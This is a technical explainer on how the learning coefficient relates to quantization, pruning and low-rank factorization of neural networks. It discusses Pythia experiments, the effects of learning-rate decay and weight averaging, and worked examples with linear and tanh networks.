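The choice of m greatly affects how much rounding changes the weights. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and a typical one is 0.05. With m = 1 and n_q = 16, the step is 0.14 and the typical weight rounds to zero. Lowering m to 0.14 reduces the step to 0.02, so the typical weight moves by at most 0.01, but the few weights above 0.14 shrink. For each n_q, the study uses a search to find the m that gives the lowest loss after rounding.

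The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that raises the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. A network with a higher critical n_q is harder to compress. The tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.65. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), quantizing small language models to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 11%, or about 0.1 nats of loss, when the models had been trained with one of the two better optimizers.

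In the Pythia models, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Linear fits over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. The quantization procedure failed on the last checkpoint, at step 90,000, of the models with 14 and 70 million weights. The curves had similar shapes for three choices of tolerance.

Urdshals and colleagues also tried a cruder method, setting m to the size of the largest weight. The critical n_q still rose with the LLC estimate, but straight lines fitted less well. They suggest that the optimized grid probes the loss closer to the trained solution. A simpler problem with the cruder method is that a single unusually large weight sets the step for all the others.

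### The formula's numbers

At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. With λ estimated at 200, the prediction is 0.000014 bits for the smallest Pythia model and 0.00000003 bits for the one with 6.9 billion weights. The coarsest grid in the experiment has three values, −m, 0 and m, and takes 1.6 bits per weight.

Better estimates of λ would not close this gap, because λ can't exceed d/2 and so the formula can't give more than half a bit per weight at this tolerance. Most of the bits must come from the constant c and the range of the weights, which the formula leaves out. Without them, the prediction also depends on the units used for the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, and using 0.72 instead of 0.5 cuts the prediction by more than half.

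Even if the constant stayed the same throughout training, the formula would predict far too small a change in the number of bits. For the critical n_q to rise by 10% in the smallest model, λ would have to rise by about 1.9 million, but the estimates of λ are in the hundreds. The formula also implies that the same rise in λ affects the number of bits about 490 times less in the largest model than in the smallest. The study does not compare models in this way.

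The experiment found a strong correlation but did not confirm the formula's numerical predictions, and Urdshals and colleagues don't claim that it did. They take the fits as an independent sign that the estimates contain meaningful information about complexity, despite the sampler problems described earlier. If the estimate counts only the directions that matter at the sampler's resolution, it could track the true complexity without matching its value.

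### Levels or bits

The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, linear in λ, so it predicts that n_q itself would rise exponentially if the changes were large. The study's introduction also discusses compressibility in bits, but its results describe n_q as rising linearly with the LLC, "as expected" from the formula.

An R² of 0.98 is not enough to tell which of the two is linear. A straight line fits an exactly exponential relationship with an R² of 0.98 if n_q triples over a range of evenly spaced LLC estimates. Under the rounding estimate, n_q would be proportional to the square root of the LLC estimate, provided that the LLC estimate is proportional to the Hessian trace and m stays the same. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.99 if the LLC estimate quadruples. Distinguishing the linear, exponential and square-root relationships would require fitting all three to the same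 checkpoints, including those that the published fits leave out.

The size of the weights could also affect the result. Rounding to a grid with step h disturbs a network much like absolute Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of h/√12. In the noise tests on the same checkpoints, the critical noise level had no clear relationship with the LLC, but the critical n_q rises smoothly with the LLC. Growth in m could explain the difference, because the number of levels is roughly 2m/h. If the weights grow during training, n_q can rise even though the network tolerates the same absolute step as before.

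Something besides curvature may well contribute to the trend in n_q. Ji and colleagues found that Hessian traces in Pythia-1B fell over most of training, which should have made rounding to a fixed step less harmful, though they used bracket strings, and traces on ordinary text may behave differently. Measuring m and the trace at each checkpoint would show how much of the trend comes from the size of the weights and how much from the shape of the loss.

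### Training time as a common cause

Both the LLC estimate and the critical n_q rise during training, so this comparison has the same weakness as the noise tests. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical n_q against the training step, and the curves look much like those against the LLC. They say this is expected because the LLC increases with the training step. But the similarity also means that the training step predicts compressibility about as well as the LLC does, without any need for estimation.

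*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) shows how a common cause could work. In this model, a network learns a long list of patterns, starting with the strongest. Quantization disturbs the patterns the network has already learned, so the damage grows as it learns more. With training time t, the test loss falls as t^(−χ) and the damage from quantization grows as t^γ, where χ + γ equals a constant ρ. In the simplest kind of training, ρ = 1, so if χ = 0.25, then γ = 0.75, and training 16 times as long halves the test loss and multiplies the damage by 8. A coefficient that counted the learned patterns would correlate with the damage even though neither caused the other.

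The theory agrees with earlier experiments by Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al., who found in 2024 that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data. But the theory has no term for the learning rate, and more recent work indicates that the learning rate matters more than the amount of data.

### The effect of learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Most schedules lower it gradually, often along a cosine curve. The Pythia models' learning rate fell this way over the checkpoints in the compression study. Other schedules keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, which lets researchers separate its effect from that of training time.

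Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. They used GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits and measured the damage as the percentage increase in loss. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage increased quickly at the start of training and then hardly changed until the learning rate began to fall, when it rose sharply, well above any earlier level. In the four OLMo2 models, the damage grew gradually while the learning rate declined slowly, then sharply during a short, steep decline at the end.

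To check that the learning rate was responsible, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their own model with 160 million weights at a constant rate and started the decay at different points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, as well as at the end of the 100-billion-token run. The damage was similar after every decay, despite large differences in the amount of training data. When they repeated part of the earlier work by Kumar and colleagues with a cosine schedule, the damage again rose with the amount of data. When they used a constant rate and a late decay instead, it rose more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and not at all in one with 160 million.

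The amount of data may still matter despite these results. Even at a constant learning rate, the damage to the 160-million-weight model increased slightly over time. The models in Springer and colleagues' noise tests also became more fragile with more data, even though all ended at a learning rate of zero. Their main results go up to about 4,300 tokens per weight, compared with about 625 in the longest of these runs. Their noise also had a fixed size, while GPTQ scales its grid to the weights and compensates for errors. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

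A high learning rate keeps training out of regions of high curvature, and lowering it lets training enter them. Along a direction of curvature μ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ημ. If μ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away from the minimum. Language models train with noisy gradients and more complicated optimizers, so the exact threshold doesn't carry over, but lowering the learning rate still seems to allow higher curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much a model's predictions change when Gaussian noise is added to its weights, and used this as a stand-in for curvature. In the two models with a constant rate and a late decay, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, this sensitivity was flat at first and rose sharply once the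 rate fell.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace in their 160-million-weight model. The trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay, closely following the damage from quantization. The largest curvature followed the damage less closely, because it also rose early in the constant phase, when the other curvatures remained small. The rounding estimate predicts this pattern, since it depends on the sum of the curvatures and not on the largest one. GPTQ compensates for part of its error, so its damage would not necessarily have followed the trace. By the rounding estimate, if every curvature rose tenfold, keeping the loss the same would take about 1.7 more bits per weight.

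The steepness of the loss around the trained weights can matter more than how far quantization moves them. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared models trained with different peak learning rates. Quantization moved the weights farther in models trained with higher rates but raised their loss less, because the basins around them were flatter. In one pair with similar losses before quantization, the model trained with three times the learning rate degraded less at low precision, with no apparent downside. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also helped, but less.

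None of these experiments estimated the LLC. A run with a long phase of constant learning rate would test its link with quantization much better than the Pythia models do. If the estimate kept rising through that phase while the damage stayed flat, the correlation in Pythia would largely be due to the training schedule. If the estimate also levelled off, then jumped when the learning rate fell, it would be tracking compressibility and not just time. One would still have to compare it with the trace, which already has both properties and a direct derivation from the size of the rounding error.

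### Averaging weights and searching for flat regions

Researchers can also change the curvature on purpose and see whether quantization becomes easier. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints is one way that takes little compute. In the 160-million-weight model of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase had a higher loss than models with a decayed learning rate, but a lower loss after quantization to 3 bits. Averaging models from different training runs had a similar effect. The released versions of the larger OLMo2 models are averages of this kind, and they degraded less under quantization than any of the models that went into them.

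Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain the benefit as a trade-off. Averaging cancels some of the random fluctuation in the weights, but it also includes older weights, which have learned less. An equal average of ten checkpoints keeps 10% of the variance of a single one, and its weights are on average 4.5 checkpoints old. If the newer checkpoints count for more, with a share that falls linearly with age, 13% of the variance remains and the average age is 3. (This treats the fluctuations at different checkpoints as independent.)

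Which average is better depends on the grid. In OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, the ranking of the two methods reversed between 4 bits and 2 bits. Wang and colleagues theorize that a coarser grid favours an average with less fluctuation and a finer grid favours one with newer weights. This is consistent with the rounding estimate, in which the loss after rounding is about L + h² Tr(H)/24. A 2-bit grid covers the same range in 3 steps that a 4-bit grid covers in 15, so its step h is five times as large and the trace is multiplied by a factor 25 times as large. No single number per network can therefore predict which of two networks will quantize better at every precision.

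A small increase in bits per weight makes up for a moderate difference in curvature. Suppose a model has a Hessian trace of 1,000 when trained with averaging and 1,340 when trained with a decayed learning rate. With equal quantization steps, the rounding estimate implies 34% more damage to the decayed model, and about a fifth of a bit more per weight would offset it.

Sharpness-aware training takes a more direct approach, disturbing the weights during training and favoring solutions whose loss changes little as a result. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, 4-bit quantization raised the perplexity of models trained with the Muon optimizer by 10.96% without sharpness-aware training and by 10.20% with it. For models trained with AdamW, the increase fell from 11.12% to about 10.4%. Sharpness-aware training did not help models trained with SGD, which quantization degraded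 the most. The choice of optimizer made a bigger difference than sharpness-aware training did.

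## Pruning and low-rank factorization

Pruning removes weights, one at a time or in groups such as hidden units, whereas quantization keeps every weight and stores it less precisely. Low-rank factorization replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. A network with a low λ has many redundant combinations of weights, but it is not necessarily easy to prune, because pruning removes particular weights or units and a redundant combination may involve many of them at once.

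### Deleting a weight

For the earlier loss (u + v − 1)², λ is 1/2 at every solution. At (1, 0), deleting v leaves the loss at zero. At (½, ½), setting u to zero raises the loss to ¼, and retraining v to 1 brings it back to zero. In general, deleting u without retraining v raises the loss to u², which is 10,000 at (100, −99). One weight is always enough to reach zero loss, but at most solutions deleting either weight raises the loss unless the other is retrained.

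*Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) traces curvature-based pruning back to two methods that treat the remaining weights differently. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) holds them fixed and estimates the increase in loss from deleting a weight w_i as ½H_ii w_i². For deleting u at a minimum of (u + v − 1)², this gives u², the correct increase without retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also calculates how the remaining weights should move to compensate, which reduces the increase to zero in this example.

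The first estimate is related to the noise tests because its sum over all weights also determines how much small relative noise raises the loss on average. A network that tolerates such noise should therefore also tolerate the deletion of a typical weight. This inference is only approximate, because deletion changes a weight by its full size and the loss may no longer be quadratic at that distance.

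### Deleting and merging units

A hidden unit with output a·tanh(bx) contributes nothing if a or b is zero, so deleting it doesn't change the function. Two active units with the same b are also redundant. Deleting one of them changes the function, but merging them into a single unit with output weight a₁ + a₂ preserves it.

Suppose the data follow a single unit, A·tanh(Bx), and the network has two. There are then several ways to represent the function exactly.

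| Solution | λ | Cost of deleting the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| The first unit does everything, and the second has a₂ = 0 | 3/2 | 0 |
| Both units have b = B and output weight A/2 | 5/4 | A²/4 times the average of tanh²(Bx) |
| Network with only one unit | 1 | – |

In the first row, assuming b₂ is not 0, B or −B, the excess loss behaves like a sum of three squares, one each for errors in a₁, b₁ and a₂. In the second row, the sum of the output weights and one combination of the input weights each contribute 1/2 to the coefficient. The loss rises only as the fourth power of the difference between the two input weights, which adds 1/4. The formula for one-input networks in Aoyagi (2010), *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, gives the same two values. So deletion damages only the solution with the lower coefficient.

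*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) turns these rules into an algorithm for tanh networks with one hidden layer and biases. The algorithm removes units with zero input weight after moving their constant output into the output bias, merges units whose input weights and biases are equal or opposite, and removes any merged unit whose output weight is zero. The resulting network computes the same function with as few units as possible, and the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of units.

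There is also redundancy among units that are merely similar. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* that one can thin out a cluster of similar units by changing how strongly each remaining unit counts. The new strengths preserve the averages of all products of up to k of a unit's weights. The number of units a layer needs then grows only as a power of the logarithm of its original width. However, the result has little bearing on layers of ordinary size. For units with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the error is guaranteed to vanish only if k is at least 40, and thinning a cluster could then leave as many as 4 quadrillion units.

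### Detecting a network that is almost compressible

Training rarely produces exact redundancy, and λ doesn't always reflect approximate redundancy. If the second tanh unit has an output weight of 0.001 instead of 0, and its input weight differs from the first unit's, the solution is regular and λ = 2, even though deleting the unit raises the loss by less than 10⁻⁶. λ doesn't reflect this redundancy because it is the slope of the volume law in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. The slope at an ordinary tolerance would reflect most of it.

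One could instead look for an exactly compressible network nearby. Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each weight by at most ε can produce a network that needs no more than r units. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The difficulty comes from merging. A unit's input weight and bias are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Units whose points lie in the same square of width 2ε can all move to its centre and merge, so the best compression depends on covering the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to lay out points so that a small enough cover exists only if a given logical formula has a solution. A simple greedy method gives an upper bound on the number of units needed, but it can miss better groupings. Its running time grows at most with the square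 of the number of units.

The proof concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for trained networks. NP-complete problems can often be approximated well in practice. Being close to a compressible network is sufficient for approximate compression but not necessary, since a small network with very different weights may compute nearly the same function, either on all inputs or only on those that matter. Still, unless P = NP, no quickly computable number, including an LLC estimate, can determine the size of the smallest nearby network in every case.

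### One function, several coefficients

Linear networks allow an exact comparison between λ and what compression can achieve. A linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. It has 200 weights, but its output depends only on the product BA. Suppose the data follow y = Wx plus noise, where W has rank 2, meaning that the outputs depend on only two combinations of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size, the excess loss is the sum of the squared entries of BA − W.

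Many pairs of matrices have the product W, and their ranks can differ. If A has rank s and B has rank t, the number of curved directions is

100 − (10 − s)(10 − t).

The sum s + t is at most 12, because the product would otherwise have a rank above 2. When the sum is 12, all the remaining directions are completely flat, so λ is half the number of curved directions.

| Rank of A | Rank of B | λ | Weights left after factorizing A and B separately |
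|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 140 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 | 180 |
| 6 | 6 | 42 | 200 |
| 2 | 2 | 42 | 80 |

In the first row, B is invertible, so we can use the entries of BA as coordinates in place of those of A, and the loss is a sum of 100 squares. In the last row, the loss is curved in only 36 directions. These contribute 18 to the learning coefficient, and the spare capacity contributes another 24 through terms that grow as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum.

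No solution has a coefficient below 42. As *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes, Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the coefficient for every combination of layer sizes and rank in 2005. With n inputs, n outputs, H hidden units and a target of rank r, it is

λ = (H + r)(4n − H − r)/8

if H + r is even and no more than 2n. For this network that gives 12 · 28/8 = 42. This is the global coefficient, the smallest of the local ones. Kurumadani's general upper bound gives only 50, a case in which the bound is not tight.

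Two hidden units are enough to represent W. A network with only two has 40 weights and 4 flat directions, because the hidden units can be mixed by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, so λ = 36/2 = 18. The large network's coefficient therefore doesn't measure the complexity of its compressed form. With a million examples, the leading term of the description length gives a code word of 837 bits in the large architecture and 359 in the small one.

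Depth changes the coefficient too. For the same rank-2 function, a single 10 × 10 matrix has λ = 50, while a chain of three such matrices has λ = 39.5 by Aoyagi's formula for deeper linear networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) concludes that the coefficient falls as layers are added, and extends the analysis of linear networks to ReLU units. The coefficient of this rank-2 function can thus be 50, 42, 39.5 or 18, depending on the architecture.

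The last column of the table shows that the solution with the lowest λ isn't always the easiest to factorize. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank k is a product of a 10 × k matrix and a k × 10 matrix, which have 20k weights in total, so factorizing it saves weights only if k is below 5. At ranks 6 and 6, λ has its lowest value, 42, but factorizing the two matrices separately saves nothing. At ranks 2 and 10, λ is highest, and factorizing saves 60 weights. At ranks 2 and 2, λ is also 42, and the saving is 120. Multiplying A and B first and factorizing the product would leave 40 weights in every case, but this wouldn't work with a nonlinearity between the layers.

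Deleting hidden units gives equally varied results. Suppose W copies two of the inputs to the outputs and ignores the rest. If two hidden units carry those inputs and the other eight are idle, deleting the eight doesn't change the loss. We can then rotate the hidden layer so that all ten units contribute equally, and undo the rotation in B. The function doesn't change, and λ stays at 42. But deleting any one unit now raises the loss by 0.04, and deleting eight raises it by at least 1.28, compared with 2 for deleting all ten. Retraining the remaining two units would bring the loss back to zero.

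### Factorizing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested factorization on the Pythia models using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. Keeping the n largest terms for a d₁ × d₂ matrix requires storing n(d₁ + d₂ + 1) numbers. For a square matrix, this saves space only if one drops more than half the terms.

Following earlier work on language models, they factorized all the matrices in selected layers, never choosing the first layer, the last layer or two consecutive layers. They left the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors unchanged. They measured compression by the fraction of the model's weights that remained. The critical compression fraction is the fraction at which the loss has risen by 0.5 nats, so a higher value means the model is harder to compress.

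These choices limit how low the fraction can go, because more than half of the layers always stay intact. The larger models are more informative, because in the smallest ones the token tables also contain most of the weights. In the model with 31 million weights, the two tables hold about 26 million, so the fraction would stay above 0.9 even if factorization removed the selected layers entirely.

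The critical fraction mostly rose with the LLC estimate, as expected if networks with a higher LLC are harder to compress. The main exception was the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, whose critical fraction levelled off at later checkpoints while its LLC estimate kept rising. Urdshals and colleagues point out that late in training, this model's loss began to rise steeply only after it had increased by 1 to 1.5 nats, well above the tolerance. That could matter because where the loss rises slowly, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in the critical fraction. But the critical fraction followed much the same curves at other tolerances.

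The critical fraction also rose with the training step, so this comparison has the same confound as the one for quantization. It also has less theoretical support, because the volume argument for quantization has no counterpart for rank. For example, in a network with no hidden layer, λ is 50 whether the 10 × 10 target has rank 2 or rank 10, although only the rank-2 matrix can be factorized without loss.

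Truncation also doesn't depend on the inputs that a matrix receives. It changes the entries as little as possible for a given rank. In the linear network with an invertible B, the signal occupies only two of the ten directions in the hidden layer. Truncating B to rank 2 preserves the whole signal if B stretches those two directions the most and removes it if B stretches them the least, although λ is 50 in both cases.

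### Pruning attention heads

Urdshals and colleagues pruned models by removing attention heads, the components that let a language model bring in information from earlier words. They picked a given fraction of the heads at random, set those heads' weight matrices to zero and left the biases unchanged. They then retrained the rest of the model for 1,000 steps at one tenth of the original learning rate, and took the lowest training loss during retraining as the pruned model's loss.

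Many of the resulting curves of loss against the fraction of heads kept were so rugged that the critical fraction was not compared with the LLC. The procedure may have caused some of this ruggedness. A random choice of heads may or may not include an important one, and the lowest loss over 1,000 steps depends on how easy the batches of text happened to be. Averaging over several choices of heads and measuring the loss on a fixed set of texts would reduce both problems.

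Retraining also makes checkpoints hard to compare. An extra 1,000 steps increase total training by 50% for the earliest checkpoint, at step 2,000, but by about 1% for one at step 90,000. An early model might therefore improve enough during retraining to hide the damage from pruning. Because retraining moves the weights away from the original solution, the final loss depends on a wider region than the small neighbourhood that defines λ.

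No later study appears to have compared LLC estimates with pruning. The closest evidence is an earlier result from Ji and colleagues on Pythia-1B. Changes in an LLC-style count tracked changes in the damage caused by deleting single components without retraining, but they barely did so for the components that carry out the task.

A future test would also have to account for the shape of the pruning curve. Zhang cites earlier experiments in which the error stayed low at first, then grew as a power law and finally levelled off at a high value, whereas quantization error grew smoothly. In Zhang's theory, pruning removes the network's weakest patterns first, and losing these barely raises the error because the network has hardly learned them. The low-error stretch should then get shorter as training continues. But deleting random heads doesn't remove patterns in order of strength, so the theory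 may not describe the Pythia experiment.

### Dividing the pruning among layers

When engineers prune a whole network to a target size, they have to decide how much to take from each layer. Amaefuna and colleagues base this on curvature. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one layer's weights, and H is that layer's block of the Hessian with a small constant added to its diagonal, the layer's score is

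gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Each layer's score is twice the largest drop in loss that a quadratic model predicts from adjusting that layer alone. The method normalizes the scores to sum to 1, then prunes a fraction of each layer proportional to its number of weights divided by its normalized score, up to a cap. For two layers of equal size with normalized scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and an overall pruning target of 50%, it removes 40% of the first and 60% of the second.

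The score measures how much further training of a layer could reduce the loss, which may have little to do with how much pruning the layer would increase it. With a single weight and the loss ½μ(w − w*)², the score is μ(w − w*)², which is zero at the trained solution. Deleting the weight there raises the loss by ½μw*². At an exact minimum every layer scores zero, so the method has no basis for choosing between layers. Amaefuna and colleagues describe the link between score and pruning damage as a modelling choice.

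The experiments don't test the score either, because they replace it with influence scores to save computation. Influence scores estimate how training examples affect the validation loss through each layer. An existing method, LayerIF, uses the same scores but converts them into pruning fractions by a simpler rule, so the experiments compare two ways of dividing the pruning among layers. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks after removing half of the weights.

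| Model | How weights were chosen within a layer | Amaefuna and colleagues | LayerIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Magnitude | 56.23% | 56.41% |
| Mistral-7B | Wanda | 58.63% | 58.67% |
| Mistral-7B | SparseGPT | 60.18% | 60.18% |
| Gemma-7B | Magnitude | 33.34% | 32.91% |
| Gemma-7B | Wanda | 49.47% | 52.30% |
| Gemma-7B | SparseGPT | 49.22% | 50.79% |

The near-tie on Mistral-7B was almost inevitable because no layer could lose more than 51% of its weights. Under that cap, the layers in the two-layer example would lose 49% and 51% of their weights instead of 40% and 60%. Gemma-7B had a looser cap of 55%, and the new rule did worse there in two of the three comparisons.

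The choice of which weights to remove within each layer mattered more than how the pruning was divided among the layers. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of the inputs they multiply. Wanda scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input. SparseGPT also takes the inputs into account, and it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, much as retraining v compensates for removing u in (u + v − 1)². On Gemma-7B, Wanda and SparseGPT both kept accuracy at least 15 points higher than magnitude pruning, whichever rule divided the pruning among the layers.
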